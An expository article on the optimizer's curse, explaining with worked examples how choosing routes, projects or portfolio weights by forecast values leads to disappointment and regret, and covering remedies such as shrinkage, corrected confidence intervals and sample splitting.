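# How optimizers acting on learned forecasts exploit the forecasts' errors

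## How a forecast becomes a decision, and why the best-looking option misleads

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of an option chosen for its good estimate to turn out worse than that estimate. Many writers call it the winner's curse, a name from the study of auctions. It arises when someone scores several options imperfectly and picks the one with the best score, because a top score usually reflects both real merit and a lucky error. The chosen option's estimate tends to be too favorable even when the scoring is careful and the estimates are all correct on average.

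The effect matters more now that software both scores the options and chooses among them. A courier firm, for example, has a model that forecasts travel costs and a program that picks the route. Grid operators schedule power stations using forecasts of tomorrow's demand, and fund managers set portfolio weights using estimated returns. In all these cases, a forecast is a model's estimate, learned from data, of a quantity the decision depends on. The optimizer is the procedure that searches the allowed actions for the one with the best forecast result. It may search millions of actions, and a forecast error can make any of them look better than it is.

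### From data to a result

Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to practical decisions, call this arrangement predict-then-optimize. The survey *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026) describes it as still the dominant approach in many applications. It is appealing because one team can build the forecast and another the optimizer, without either needing to know much about the other's work.

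The courier firm's records list the conditions of each past trip (the hour, the weather) and the time and fuel used on each road. An analyst chooses a family of models, such as straight-line formulas, and fits it by finding the settings whose forecasts come closest to the recorded values, usually in average squared error. Each new day, the fitted model uses that day's conditions to forecast the time and fuel needed for every road. The optimizer uses these forecasts as if they were exact and returns the allowed route with the lowest total. The courier then drives that route and uses whatever time and fuel the roads actually require that day.

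Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, a tutorial on the subject, writes the sequence as a chain, which in slightly simplified notation runs:

x → ĉ = h(x) → w(ĉ) → c·w(ĉ)

Here x stands for the conditions, h for the fitted model and ĉ for its list of forecast costs. Given ĉ, the optimizer picks the route w(ĉ), and c·w(ĉ) is the sum of the real costs c of the roads on that route. When costs add up like this, the losses from plugging in a forecast come from the forecast's errors. Liu shows that the optimizer then needs only the average cost of each road under the day's conditions, so a model that got those averages exactly right would lead to the best decision possible from the same information.

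Two different gaps can open at the end of the chain:

- Disappointment = c·w(ĉ) − ĉ·w(ĉ), the real cost of the chosen route minus the forecast cost of that same route.
- Regret = c·w(ĉ) − c·w(c), the real cost of the chosen route minus the real cost of the best route available.

(For gains instead of costs, the signs flip.) Disappointment is the gap between an action's result and its forecast, so a manager can measure it by comparing the budget with the invoice. Measuring regret requires knowing what another action would have cost, and firms seldom have a record of that. Regret is also never negative, while disappointment is negative whenever the result is better than forecast.

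People easily confuse being disappointed by a choice with having chosen badly, partly because "curse" sounds like a bad decision. In a blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) points out that the optimizer may be choosing sensibly, and that the mistake is to quote the winning estimate as the value of the choice. His point is about disappointment, and whether the choice was also poor is a separate question, as a small example shows.

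### Two routes

Suppose route A truly costs 10 and route B truly costs 11. Each forecast is off by 2, too high or too low with equal chance, and the two errors are independent. Both forecasts are then unbiased, meaning their errors average out to zero over many repetitions. The forecast for A, for example, is 8 half the time and 12 half the time, which averages to 10. The four possible combinations of forecasts are equally likely.

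| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Route chosen | Its forecast cost | Its real cost | Disappointment | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | A | 8 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 13 | A | 8 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 12 | 9 | B | 9 | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| 12 | 13 | A | 12 | 10 | −2 | 0 |
| Average | | | 9.25 | 10.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The optimizer's chosen routes have an average forecast cost of 9.25, which is less than either route ever costs, and an average actual cost of 10.25. Half of the eight forecasts in the table are too low and half are too high, but three of the four that the optimizer acts on are too low. The optimizer tends to choose a route when its forecast is too low, and the driver then discovers the error, whereas a forecast that is too high usually goes unnoticed because its route tends not to be chosen. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*,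 treats this as regression to the mean, in which an unusually good measurement probably contains a favourable error, so a second, independent measurement of the same thing would probably look less good.

Regret occurs only in the third row, where the errors reverse the true order of the routes and lead the driver to take B.

Small changes to the example can change disappointment without changing regret, or the reverse. Adding 1 to every forecast brings the average disappointment to zero, but the optimizer makes the same choice in every row, so regret stays at 0.25. Adding 2, the largest possible error, ensures that the true cost never exceeds the forecast, again without changing the routes chosen. Robust optimization, which picks the action with the best worst-case result over a set of possible values, builds on this kind of caution, though in less symmetrical problems it also changes the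 choice. If both routes truly cost 10 and the forecasts are the original ones, regret is zero whichever route the driver takes, but disappointment still averages 1.

It also matters that the errors are independent. If the analyst has misjudged the price of fuel, and every route's forecast is off by the same amount, A wins every time and both gaps average zero. The disappointment comes from errors that differ between options, and it tends to grow with the number of options that have their own errors.

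### Where the idea came from

Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, described the effect in 1971. They wanted to know why drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico had earned so little, by their account "something less than the local credit union". They concluded that the highest bidder for a tract tends to be the one whose experts have overestimated its value most. Oren and Williams modeled the argument mathematically in *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) and found that it held much more generally. Thaler later pointed out in *The Winner's Curse* (1988) that a winner can lose money by paying more than the tract is worth, or can merely be disappointed that it is worth less than estimated, which can happen even when the bidder makes a profit.

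In an auction, many firms estimate the value of one tract. Brown's 1974 work on capital budgeting considered the reverse case, in which one firm estimates the value of many projects and adopts a few. Brown noted that the adopted projects will tend to earn less than projected, even if the projections are unbiased across the whole set. In 1984, Harrison and March extended the point to decisions in general and called the effect "postdecision surprise". In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), Smith and Winkler introduced the term "optimizer's curse" and worked out the effect for decision analysis, the formal ranking of alternatives by estimated value.

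### Errors an optimizer can exploit

An optimizer exploits forecast errors just by searching for the option with the best forecast, because that search picks options that look better than they are more often than chance would. In the two-route example, those errors were pure noise. A fitted model also makes other kinds of error, some of which remain no matter how much data it is fitted to.

- *Sampling noise.* A model fitted to a limited number of past cases absorbs the accidents of those cases, and a different sample would have produced different forecasts.
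- *Misspecification.* A model family is well-specified if some setting of its parameters matches the truth and misspecified if none does, so that a straight line fitted to a curve stays wrong in places however many points the analyst collects.
- *Regularization.* To stop a flexible model from chasing noise, analysts penalize extreme or complicated settings during fitting, which steadies the forecasts at the price of a systematic error, typically a pull towards zero where data are scarce.
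- *Regions with little data.* The model extrapolates there, and since few recorded cases fall in such a region, even large errors in it barely affect the average that the fitting minimizes.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) argue in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that earlier work on the curse dealt almost entirely with noise. A fairly simple way to correct for noise is to choose the action with a model fitted to one half of the data and evaluate it with a model fitted to the other half, which has different random errors. This can fail when the models are misspecified or regularized, because both can then be wrong in the same places.

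### Why a good accuracy score does not settle the matter

The usual check on a forecasting model is its accuracy on held-out data, which the analyst keeps out of the fitting and uses only for testing. A low error there is good evidence that the model forecasts well on cases like those in the data. Researchers often take it as evidence for the decision too. Bastani and colleagues reviewed 53 papers in *Management Science* whose authors used a fitted model to estimate the benefit of an optimized decision. In 25 of them, the authors defended the estimate by pointing to the model's accuracy, though not always on held-out data.

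But the accuracy score is an average over the whole record, and a decision may depend on only a small part of it. Liu gives an example with two routes, one of which always costs 1 while the cost of the other changes with some condition x, such as the weather. The driver only needs to know where the changing cost crosses 1, which happens near x = 1. The best-fitting straight line follows the data closely over the full range from 0 to 8 but puts the crossing at about x = 4, so it recommends the wrong route whenever x is between about 1 and 4. Another line fits much worse overall but crosses in the right place and gives nearly perfect choices. The same mismatch can occur with real data. In the experiments of *Autocorrelated Optimize-via-Estimate* (2026), the most accurate model often failed to give the lowest regret, and the model that led to the best decisions sometimes had twice the prediction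 error of the most accurate one. Decision-focused training addresses this mismatch by fitting a forecast to the cost of the decisions it leads to.

The held-out score averages the squared error over the actions people took in the past. Disappointment raises a harder problem, since it depends on the error at one action, which the optimizer picked partly because of that error.

Bastani and colleagues give an example where the score is excellent but the decision is worthless. Let t be the size of a treatment, from 0 to 1. Its true benefit rises linearly from zero to a peak at t₀, then falls linearly back to zero at t = 1. An analyst has unlimited, noise-free data spread evenly over all treatment sizes and fits a straight line through the origin. The best-fitting slope is (1 + t₀)/2 times the height of the peak.

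If the peak is at t₀ = 0.99 and is 100 high, the fitted slope is 99.5, and the line nearly matches the true benefit over 99 per cent of the range. Its mean squared error is about 33, which means a typical error of less than 6 on a scale that runs to 100, and it accounts for 96 per cent of the variation in benefit. Because the line rises throughout, the optimizer picks t = 1, where the forecast benefit is 99.5 but the real benefit is 0. Disappointment is 99.5, and regret is 100, the entire benefit of the best treatment. Held-out data from the same even spread would give the same good score, and a fresh sample would give the same line.

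Bastani and colleagues concede that a cliff that steep is artificial, but they needed it because their example has only one variable. Most real decisions depend on many variables, and they argue that this gives a model far more room to be wrong in places that contribute little to its average error. Evidence from protein design fits this argument. In *Beyond the training set* (2023), a model with low error on randomly held-out protein sequences was much less accurate on the sequences that an optimizer proposed, which lay far from the training data.

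A direct test would compare the forecast with the result for the actions the optimizer picks. Held-out data allows this comparison only where someone has already taken the same action in similar circumstances. But an optimizer is most useful, and most vulnerable to forecast errors, when it recommends something hardly anyone has tried.

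## Choosing one project from many estimates

Choosing one capital project out of several is about the simplest decision an optimizer can make. Each project has one estimate, and the firm picks the project with the largest. Smith and Winkler analyzed this case in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It is simple enough to show exactly how far the chosen project should be expected to fall short of its estimate, and how a firm can remove that expected shortfall.

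Smith and Winkler's paper opens with an executive whose analysts recommend an innovative investment with a large expected profit. The analysis looks fair, but she recalls that results fell somewhat short when she followed such advice before. Smith and Winkler define a project's true value as the expected value that the analysts would have found with unlimited time, money and computing power, whereas a real study might have a budget of $50,000. A project's earnings also depend on luck, but good and bad luck cancel out over many decisions, so an average shortfall comes from the difference between the estimates and the true values.

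### Why disappointment is never negative on average

Write μᵢ for the true value of project i and Vᵢ for its estimate. Let k be the project with the highest estimate, which the firm adopts, and j the project with the highest true value, which nobody can identify for certain. These are gains, so disappointment is the estimate minus the true value, and two steps put a floor under it:

Vₖ − μₖ ≥ Vⱼ − μₖ ≥ Vⱼ − μⱼ

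The first step holds because Vₖ is the highest estimate, and the second because μⱼ is the highest true value, so subtracting it leaves less. If the estimate for project j is unbiased, the last expression averages zero over many repetitions of the study, so average disappointment is zero or more. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post on Smith and Winkler's paper, points out that average disappointment is exactly zero only when the estimates are certain to rank the best project first.

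The proof only requires that the estimate for the best project is not too low on average, so a firm whose analysts habitually understate every project could escape the curse. The proof holds even if the errors are correlated or not normally distributed, or if some estimates are more precise than others.

With unbiased estimates, the middle expression, Vⱼ − μₖ, has the same average as the regret, μⱼ − μₖ. Average disappointment is therefore at least as large as average regret, as in the two-route example (1.00 against 0.25). *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) gives two definitions of the curse, the winning estimate minus the true value of the selected option and the winning estimate minus the true value of the truly best option. The first difference is the disappointment, and the second is smaller on average by exactly the regret.

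### How large it gets

Smith and Winkler start with three projects whose true values are all zero. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, so the winning estimate, the highest of the three, averages 0.85. Disappointment therefore averages 85 per cent of the standard deviation of the estimates, whatever the unit and whatever true value the projects share. If the standard deviation is $2 million, the firm should expect the project it adopts to be worth $1.7 million less than its estimate.

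| Number of equally good projects | Expected disappointment, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Each extra project adds less than the one before. Going from ten projects to a hundred adds just under 1, and a million projects would bring the total to only a little less than 5.

Equal true values are the worst case for disappointment, since only noise can separate the projects. Smith and Winkler therefore also tried three projects with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ. The figures they printed for this case were wrong because of a mistake in their simulation, which a consultant, Tim Nieman, brought to their attention. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced them:

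| Gap Δ | Disappointment as first printed | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The old figures still circulate, and Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces the original chart in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. A gap of one standard deviation removes only about a third of the problem, but anyone relying on that chart would think it removes most.

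Regret, by contrast, rises and then falls as the gap widens. It is zero when the projects are equally good. At a gap of 1 the firm chooses wrongly 27 per cent of the time and loses at least 1 each time, so average regret is at least 0.27. At a gap of 3 the firm loses more per mistake but hardly ever makes one, and average regret falls below 0.1.

Rival plans for developing one oil field may share an error because they all rely on the same estimate of how much oil is there. Smith and Winkler show how the relationship between errors affects disappointment, using two equally good projects whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time, and disappointment averages half the fixed amount. If the errors always agree, disappointment averages zero. If they always have opposite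 signs, the firm always picks the overestimated project, and the disappointment is the full amount.

If the errors are normal and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the figures in the first table are multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For three projects, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the expected disappointment from 0.85 to 0.60. Correlation between the *true values* increases the expected disappointment, because the projects are closer in merit and the choice depends more on noise.

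The same error also inflates what consultants call the value added by an analysis, which is the estimated value of the recommended project minus the estimated value of the plan the firm would otherwise have followed.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior, which is what the analyst would believe about the project's value before seeing its estimate. Suppose that the true values of projects of this kind vary normally around a mean m with variance t². The estimate V equals the true value μ plus an independent normal error with variance s². Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on evidence, then multiplies two bell curves:

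exp[−(μ − m)²/2t²] × exp[−(V − μ)²/2s²]

The product is another bell curve in μ, and its mean is at its peak. Setting the slope to zero gives (μ − m)/t² = (V − μ)/s², and solving for μ gives the posterior mean, the expected true value given the estimate:

posterior mean = m + [t²/(t² + s²)](V − m)

The fraction in brackets is the weight given to the estimate. It is close to 1 when the error is small compared with the real differences between projects, and close to 0 when the estimate is mostly noise. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage because it pulls every estimate towards m, and pulls noisier estimates further.

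Choosing the project with the highest posterior mean removes the average disappointment if the prior is right. A posterior mean is correct on average for a given set of estimates, and the executive's choice depends only on those estimates, so picking the largest posterior mean does not introduce a new bias. An unbiased estimate lacks this protection because it is correct on average for a given true value, which the executive does not know. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* adds that choosing the highest posterior mean does at least as well on average as choosing the highest raw estimate, because the posterior mean is each project's expected value given everything in the study. Smith and Winkler did not spell out this argument.

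Shrinkage doesn't improve the choice among projects if all the estimates are equally precise. Suppose m = 5, t = 2, and every estimate has an error of s = 2. The weight is then one half for every project, so estimates of 10 and 9 become 7.5 and 7.0. Both estimates fall, but the projects keep the same order, so the regret from choosing among them is unchanged. Shrinkage can still affect whether the firm invests at all. If the money could earn a certain 8 elsewhere, the firm would fund the project based on the raw estimate of 10 but not on the corrected 7.5.

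Now suppose the estimate of 10 comes from a rough study with s = 4, and the estimate of 9 from a careful one with s = 1. The weights are 4/20 = 0.2 and 4/5 = 0.8. The first estimate becomes 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.0 and the second becomes 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 8.2, so the ranking reverses.

An optimizer using raw estimates would tend to make this kind of mistake repeatedly, because the noisiest options produce the most extreme estimates. The blogger titotal (2026), in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated a choice between charity programs in which the estimates for speculative programs had errors four times as large as those for well-tested ones, but the true effects of both had the same spread. A speculative program had the highest raw estimate 93 per cent of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative programs would have saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing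 the program with the highest raw estimate.

### Where the prior comes from

The firm needs some basis for choosing m and t. Ben-Haim raises this objection and proposes a method that uses neither. The firm sets a minimum acceptable value and asks how many units of error in a project's estimate would bring its value down to that minimum. With a minimum of 5, the answer is (10 − 5)/4 = 1.25 units for the rough estimate above and (9 − 5)/1 = 4 for the careful one, so the careful one wins again. With a minimum of 9.5, the rough estimate wins because the careful one is already below the minimum. The method avoids the prior, but its answer depends on where the firm sets the minimum.

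A wrong prior weakens the guarantee. If the analyst believes that t is 4 when it is really 2, the rough estimate gets a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.2 and shrinks to 7.5 instead of 6.0. That leaves 1.5 of the original 4 points of expected disappointment. A completely flat prior gives every estimate a weight of 1 and corrects nothing. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* suggests that people's priors are generally too vague. If so, shrinkage reduces the disappointment but does not eliminate it. A prior that is too narrow or has the wrong mean is more dangerous, because it can cause the analyst to pass over an exceptional project.

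One reply to the objection is to let the estimates help set the prior. Smith and Winkler use a hierarchical model in which the analyst is also unsure about the mean m, so each estimate shrinks towards a blend of the analyst's prior mean and the average of all the estimates. Empirical Bayes goes further and estimates the prior from the data. Across many similar projects, the variance of the estimates should be t² + s², where t² comes from real differences between projects and s² from errors. If past estimates average 5 and have a variance of 20, and the analyst knows the error variance is 16, then m is about 5 and t² is about 4.

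This works best with many comparable options and well-measured errors, as in online A/B tests, where a company shows randomly chosen users a new version of a product and compares them with the rest. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes a model for such tests that combines a common scale for the true effects with a separate factor for each experiment, so it can shrink some estimates more than others. A firm choosing among five unrelated factories has far less information on which to base such adjustments.

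Even with plenty of data, the shape of the prior matters. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) studies the selection of US neighborhoods by how well children from poorer families who grow up there do later in life. Researchers often use empirical Bayes with a normal prior for such estimates, but the normal curve fits these data imperfectly. In the paper's simulations, which were based on the data, this method reduced the winner's curse but did not fully correct it. The ranges it gave for the true value of the selected neighborhoods contained that value as little as 1 per cent of the time in some metropolitan areas and over 80 per cent in others.

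In 2011, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell was more skeptical of formal corrections. He agreed that estimates need adjusting by a prior, but argued that an explicit calculation can rarely do this reasonably and that most attempts adjust far too little. GiveWell has since used rougher discounts for some programs. titotal gives the example of deworming, whose estimated benefit GiveWell multiplies by 0.13 because the finding might not replicate. This discount is a judgment about one program and is hard to check, but a guessed value of t is also hard to check.

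### Confidence intervals for a winner

Andrews and colleagues take another approach, which needs no prior. They keep the same choice of project and calculate what range of true values is compatible with the winner's estimate. The ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval, which runs 1.96 standard deviations either side of an estimate, contains the true value 95 per cent of the time for a project picked in advance. For the winner among ten equally good projects with independent errors, it contains the true value only about 78 per cent of the time (0.975 to the tenth power). With a hundred projects, the figure is 8 per cent.

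The crudest correction is to widen the intervals until they all contain the true values with 95 per cent probability, so that the winner's interval is reliable whichever project wins. This takes about 2.8 standard deviations on each side for ten projects and about 3.5 for a hundred. But the intervals are just as wide when one project is far ahead of the rest, even though selection then hardly distorts its estimate.

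A conditional interval accounts for the fact that the winner's estimate had to beat the runner-up's. Given that it won, its estimate follows a bell curve with everything below the runner-up's figure cut off, and the interval contains the true values that would make the observed estimate unsurprising under that curve. If the winner is far ahead, the cutoff hardly matters. If it won narrowly, even a very low true value could have produced the result, and the interval can become enormous. Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid in most cases. It starts with the wide intervals built to cover every project's true value at once and makes the conditional correction within them, which limits how wide the result can be.

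In the neighborhood data, the selected neighborhoods still looked better under the methods with these guarantees, but the benefit was smaller and less certain. In the 50 largest metropolitan areas, the ordinary estimates implied that children in the selected neighborhoods would end up 12.25 percentile points higher in the income distribution than those in the average neighborhood where families with housing vouchers lived. The hybrid estimate was 10.27 points and the conditional one 8.19. The ordinary intervals were 1.13 points wide on average, the hybrid ones 3.58 and the conditional ones 21.46.

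Zrnic and Fithian's *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) presents an interval for the winner's true value that adapts to how closely the rivals compete. To decide whether a value v belongs in the interval, the method supposes that the winner's true value is v and that each rival with a lower estimate has a true value a third of the way from that estimate up to v, the arrangement most favorable to keeping v. It then finds the smallest radius r such that, with 95 per cent probability, every estimate lands within r of its supposed true value, except that a project far behind may miss by up to half its distance from the leader. The interval includes v if the winner's actual estimate is within r of v.

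Projects far behind the winner almost never exceed their larger allowance, so they use up little of the permitted 5 per cent. As the winner's lead grows, r falls towards the ordinary 1.96 standard deviations. The interval is also shorter above the estimate than below it, which makes sense when the estimate is probably too high. Zrnic and Fithian prove that the interval contains the winner's true value at least 95 per cent of the time, however the errors depend on one another, provided that the statistician can bound the size of each error.

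The executive can use any of these intervals to judge how far to trust the promised figure. But they only assess the project already selected, so they would not have led her to choose the project with the careful estimate of 9 over the one with the rough estimate of 10.

### Promised and realized gains

The effect has less support from real decisions than from theory. Smith and Winkler noted that, though common in practice, it may be hard to prove with real data. A project chosen for its high estimate can fall short because the estimate was too high by chance, because its sponsors exaggerated, or because the market changed, and the firm sees only the total shortfall.

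An American job-training program provides an unusually clear comparison, though it was not a capital project. Between 1985 and 1988, the JOBSTART experiment randomly assigned young high school dropouts at 13 sites either to training and job-placement help or to a control group. One site, the Center for Employment Training in San Jose, raised earnings by more than $6,500 per person over the third and fourth years. The effects at the other 12 sites were small and not statistically significant. The US Department of Labor then supported a trial of the San Jose model at 12 new sites, where the estimated effect over the third and fourth years was a loss of $1,135, with a standard error of about $1,315.

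Andrews and colleagues tested whether the winner's curse explained the gap between San Jose's original result and those at the new sites, and concluded that the curse alone could not. In simulations based on the 13 original estimates, the ordinary estimate for the winning site was too high about 85 per cent of the time, and its 95 per cent interval contained the true effect only about 80 per cent of the time. But when they applied the conditional and hybrid corrections to the actual results, the figures for San Jose barely changed. Even at the four new sites that followed the San Jose model closely, the effect was −$1,556, significantly below the original. The standard errors in their analysis are partly reconstructed, because the original ones and the underlying data are no longer accessible, but San Jose had also done well in a separate experiment. A more likely explanation is that something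 about San Jose, perhaps the center's ties to local employers, did not transfer to the other sites.

A large disappointment after a selection does not prove that the optimizer's curse caused it, because the effect itself may have changed. Separating the two causes takes a calculation like this one.

Online experiments offer far more decisions to study, but a company rarely observes the realized gain directly, because it no longer has a control group once it launches a feature to everyone. It can instead split the users in each experiment, choose the winner with one part and measure its gain with the other. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) finds that repeating this with the parts exchanged gives a far less biased estimate than choosing and measuring with the same users. Adding more experiments does not reduce the bias from using the same users for both, because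 the noise within each experiment still tends to inflate the winner's measured gain.

Splitting can lead to a worse choice because the company chooses with less data. In the JOBSTART simulations, using half the participants to choose the site lowered the average effect of the chosen site by over 25 per cent. Splitting also does not remove the bias common to both halves that Bastani and colleagues describe.

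Xu, Thomadsen and Zhang (2025), in *The Winner's Curse in Data-Driven Decision-Making*, find an economically significant curse in A/B testing, personalized targeting and the choice of which products to stock. Their results show how large the curse would be in realistic settings, but do not compare predicted gains with what companies later earned. Their remedy uses the bootstrap, which generates many artificial samples from the data to imitate its randomness. The general idea is to repeat the selection in each sample, measure how much the winner's estimate exceeds its assumed true value, and subtract that excess from the real winner's estimate. Gelman, in *The optimizer's curse*, recalls proposing a version of this in 2007, alongside hierarchical models. A simple bootstrap that treats the original estimates as the truth will tend to correct too little, because noise has already spread those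 estimates further apart than the true values.

Inflated estimates can also lead to poor decisions later. Kessler's *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, a paper from Amazon, considers companies that divide resources between product groups according to the estimated impact of the features each group has launched. Ordinary estimates can overstate that impact significantly, so that resources go to the wrong groups. Bayesian estimates avoid this if the prior is right.

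The way a company counts successes may also affect how its teams run experiments. If it credits a team with every estimate that passes a significance test, the team can gain from noisy tests, because lucky results count in full and unlucky ones are dropped. *Incentive Alignment in Online Experimentation* (2026) shows with a theoretical model that this conflict of interest can reduce the value of a whole experimentation program to zero, and that changing the significance threshold does not reliably fix it. Shrinkage and sample splitting can help even before anyone runs a test, because a team that expects the company to discount lucky results has less reason to seek them.

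## Building a share portfolio from estimated returns

An investor dividing money among shares decides how much to put into each, whereas a firm choosing among projects adopts one and drops the rest. The investor can also hold a negative amount by selling short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. Every error in the estimates therefore changes the size of some position, and the errors add up across the portfolio.

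### From estimates to weights

In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz proposed that investors weigh a portfolio's average return against its variance. In the usual version, an investor chooses w, the fractions of wealth to put into N risky assets, to maximize

U(w) = w·m − (g/2) w·Sw

Here m lists the assets' average returns above the riskless rate, such as the rate on Treasury bills. The covariance matrix S holds the variance of each asset's return and the covariance of each pair, which measures how closely the two returns move together. The number g is the investor's risk aversion. Money not in the risky assets earns the riskless rate. Utility U is measured in the same units as a return, so a utility of 0.5 per cent a month means the investor would accept a guaranteed 0.5 per cent a month above the riskless rate in place of the portfolio.

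Setting the slope of U to zero gives m = gSw, and so the best weights are

w = (1/g)S⁻¹m

where S⁻¹, the inverse of S, undoes multiplication by S. With a single asset, this just means dividing by the variance. If the asset earns 0.5 per cent a month above the riskless rate with a standard deviation of 5 per cent, an investor with g = 3 puts 0.005/(3 × 0.0025), or 67 per cent, of her wealth into it. If she had estimated 1 per cent instead, she would have borrowed money to put in 133 per cent.

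She knows neither m nor S. The simplest form of predict-then-optimize is to compute the averages and covariances of past returns and use them in the formula as if they were exact.

### Similar assets and extreme weights

With several assets, S⁻¹ can turn a small error into a huge position. Take two assets with the same variance s² and correlation ρ. The formula then splits into two parts:

w₁ + w₂ = (m₁ + m₂)/[gs²(1 + ρ)]

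w₁ − w₂ = (m₁ − m₂)/[gs²(1 − ρ)]

If the correlation is 0.99, the formula divides the sum of the estimated returns by 1.99 but their difference by 0.01. Two nearly identical assets rise and fall together, so buying one and selling the other carries little risk. Even a slight advantage in return therefore justifies doing it on a large scale, provided the advantage is real and not an error in the estimates.

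*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), a draft of *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), gives an example with this correlation. Both assets truly return 8 per cent a year with a standard deviation of 20 per cent, so the investor should hold equal amounts. If she estimates the first asset's return at 9 per cent, the formula puts 635 per cent in the first asset and −535 per cent in the second, once the weights are rescaled to add up to 100 per cent. With a correlation of 0.5, the same mistake would give harmless weights of 59 and 41 per cent.

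The 635/−535 portfolio does less harm than its extreme weights suggest. Its forecast return is 14.4 per cent, but it actually earns 8 per cent, like any other mix of these two assets. Its standard deviation is 26 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the equal split. Trading costs on such large positions would make the outcome worse.

Practitioners disagree about how to interpret examples like this. In *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma* (1989), Michaud wrote that the method tends to magnify the effects of input errors and, without constraints, can do worse than equal weights. His description of optimizers as "error maximizers" became common. Kritzman replied in 2006 that the criticism was hype, because large mistakes in weights occur mainly between close substitutes, where they hardly change the portfolio's returns. In a 2019 comment, Michaud, who heads an investment advisory firm, disputed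 this and pointed out that Kritzman's paper consists of two examples.

Kritzman has a point about any one pair of assets. The difference between the returns of close substitutes is also easier to estimate, because their common movements cancel out. With ten years of data, the error in that difference has a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points at a correlation of 0.99, but 6.3 points at a correlation of 0.5. The errors are smaller for similar assets, but the optimizer magnifies them more. When the estimates are plain averages of past returns, these two effects cancel exactly, and the remaining loss grows with the number of assets but doesn't depend on their correlations.

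### The promise and the result

To calculate this loss, suppose the investor knows S and estimates only m, using the average m̂ of T months of independent, normally distributed returns. She holds ŵ = (1/g)S⁻¹m̂. Let θ² = m·S⁻¹m, the squared Sharpe ratio of the best portfolio. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the riskless rate divided by the standard deviation. At the true best weights, U reaches its maximum, θ²/(2g).

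The promised utility replaces m by m̂ throughout, which gives m̂·S⁻¹m̂/(2g). Any N assets can be recombined into N uncorrelated portfolios, and θ² is the sum of their squared Sharpe ratios. With T months of data, the estimate of each of these ratios has an independent error with variance 1/T. Squaring an unbiased but noisy number raises its average by the variance of the noise, so each of the N squares comes out too high by 1/T:

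average promise = θ²/(2g) + N/(2gT)

For the result, the loss from holding ŵ instead of the best weights w* works out as

U(w*) − U(ŵ) = (g/2)(ŵ − w*)·S(ŵ − w*) = (m̂ − m)·S⁻¹(m̂ − m)/(2g)

The last expression contains only noise, again in N independent pieces with an average square of 1/T. So

average result = θ²/(2g) − N/(2gT)

*Optimal Portfolio Choice with Parameter Uncertainty* (Kan and Zhou, 2005) derives this shortfall, which gives an average regret of N/(2gT). The predicted result exceeds the best achievable result by the same amount on average, so average disappointment is exactly twice the regret, or N/(gT).

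For 25 assets, 120 months of data, g = 3 and a squared monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.04, the average figures in per cent a month, rounded, are:

| | Return above the riskless rate | Cost of risk | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best portfolio | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Estimated portfolio, as promised | 8.28 | 4.14 | 4.14 |
| Estimated portfolio, as it turns out | 1.33 | 4.14 | −2.81 |

The estimated portfolio earns as much on average as the best one. Its weights are too high as often as too low, so the errors cancel in the average return, but they still add to the risk. The standard deviation of the portfolio is about 17 per cent a month, against 7 for the best one, because the optimizer has taken on risk to earn returns that exist only in the sample. An investor who left all her money in Treasury bills would be better off, with a utility of zero. With these numbers, she would need N/θ² = 625 months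 of data, or 52 years, before the estimated portfolio gave her as much utility on average as the bills.

Disappointment grows much faster with the number of assets in a portfolio than with the number of projects when a firm chooses only one. The single choice is affected only by the largest overestimate. In a portfolio, every error adds to the disappointment, because the optimizer buys assets whose returns are estimated too high and sells those whose returns are estimated too low. Ten times as many assets therefore give ten times the disappointment.

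Shrinkage also has a greater effect here, because pulling every estimate towards zero by the same proportion reduces every position. In the example, the best proportion of each estimate to keep is θ²/(θ² + N/T), about a sixth, which raises average utility from −2.81 to 0.11 per cent a month. But the investor can't calculate this proportion exactly, because θ² is also unknown.

### Errors in returns and errors in risks

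Estimating S as well lowers the average result to −7.12 per cent a month, according to Kan and Zhou's formulas with the numbers above. The predicted result rises to 5.34 per cent, because the inverse of an estimated covariance matrix is too large on average, which inflates the positions by 29 per cent.

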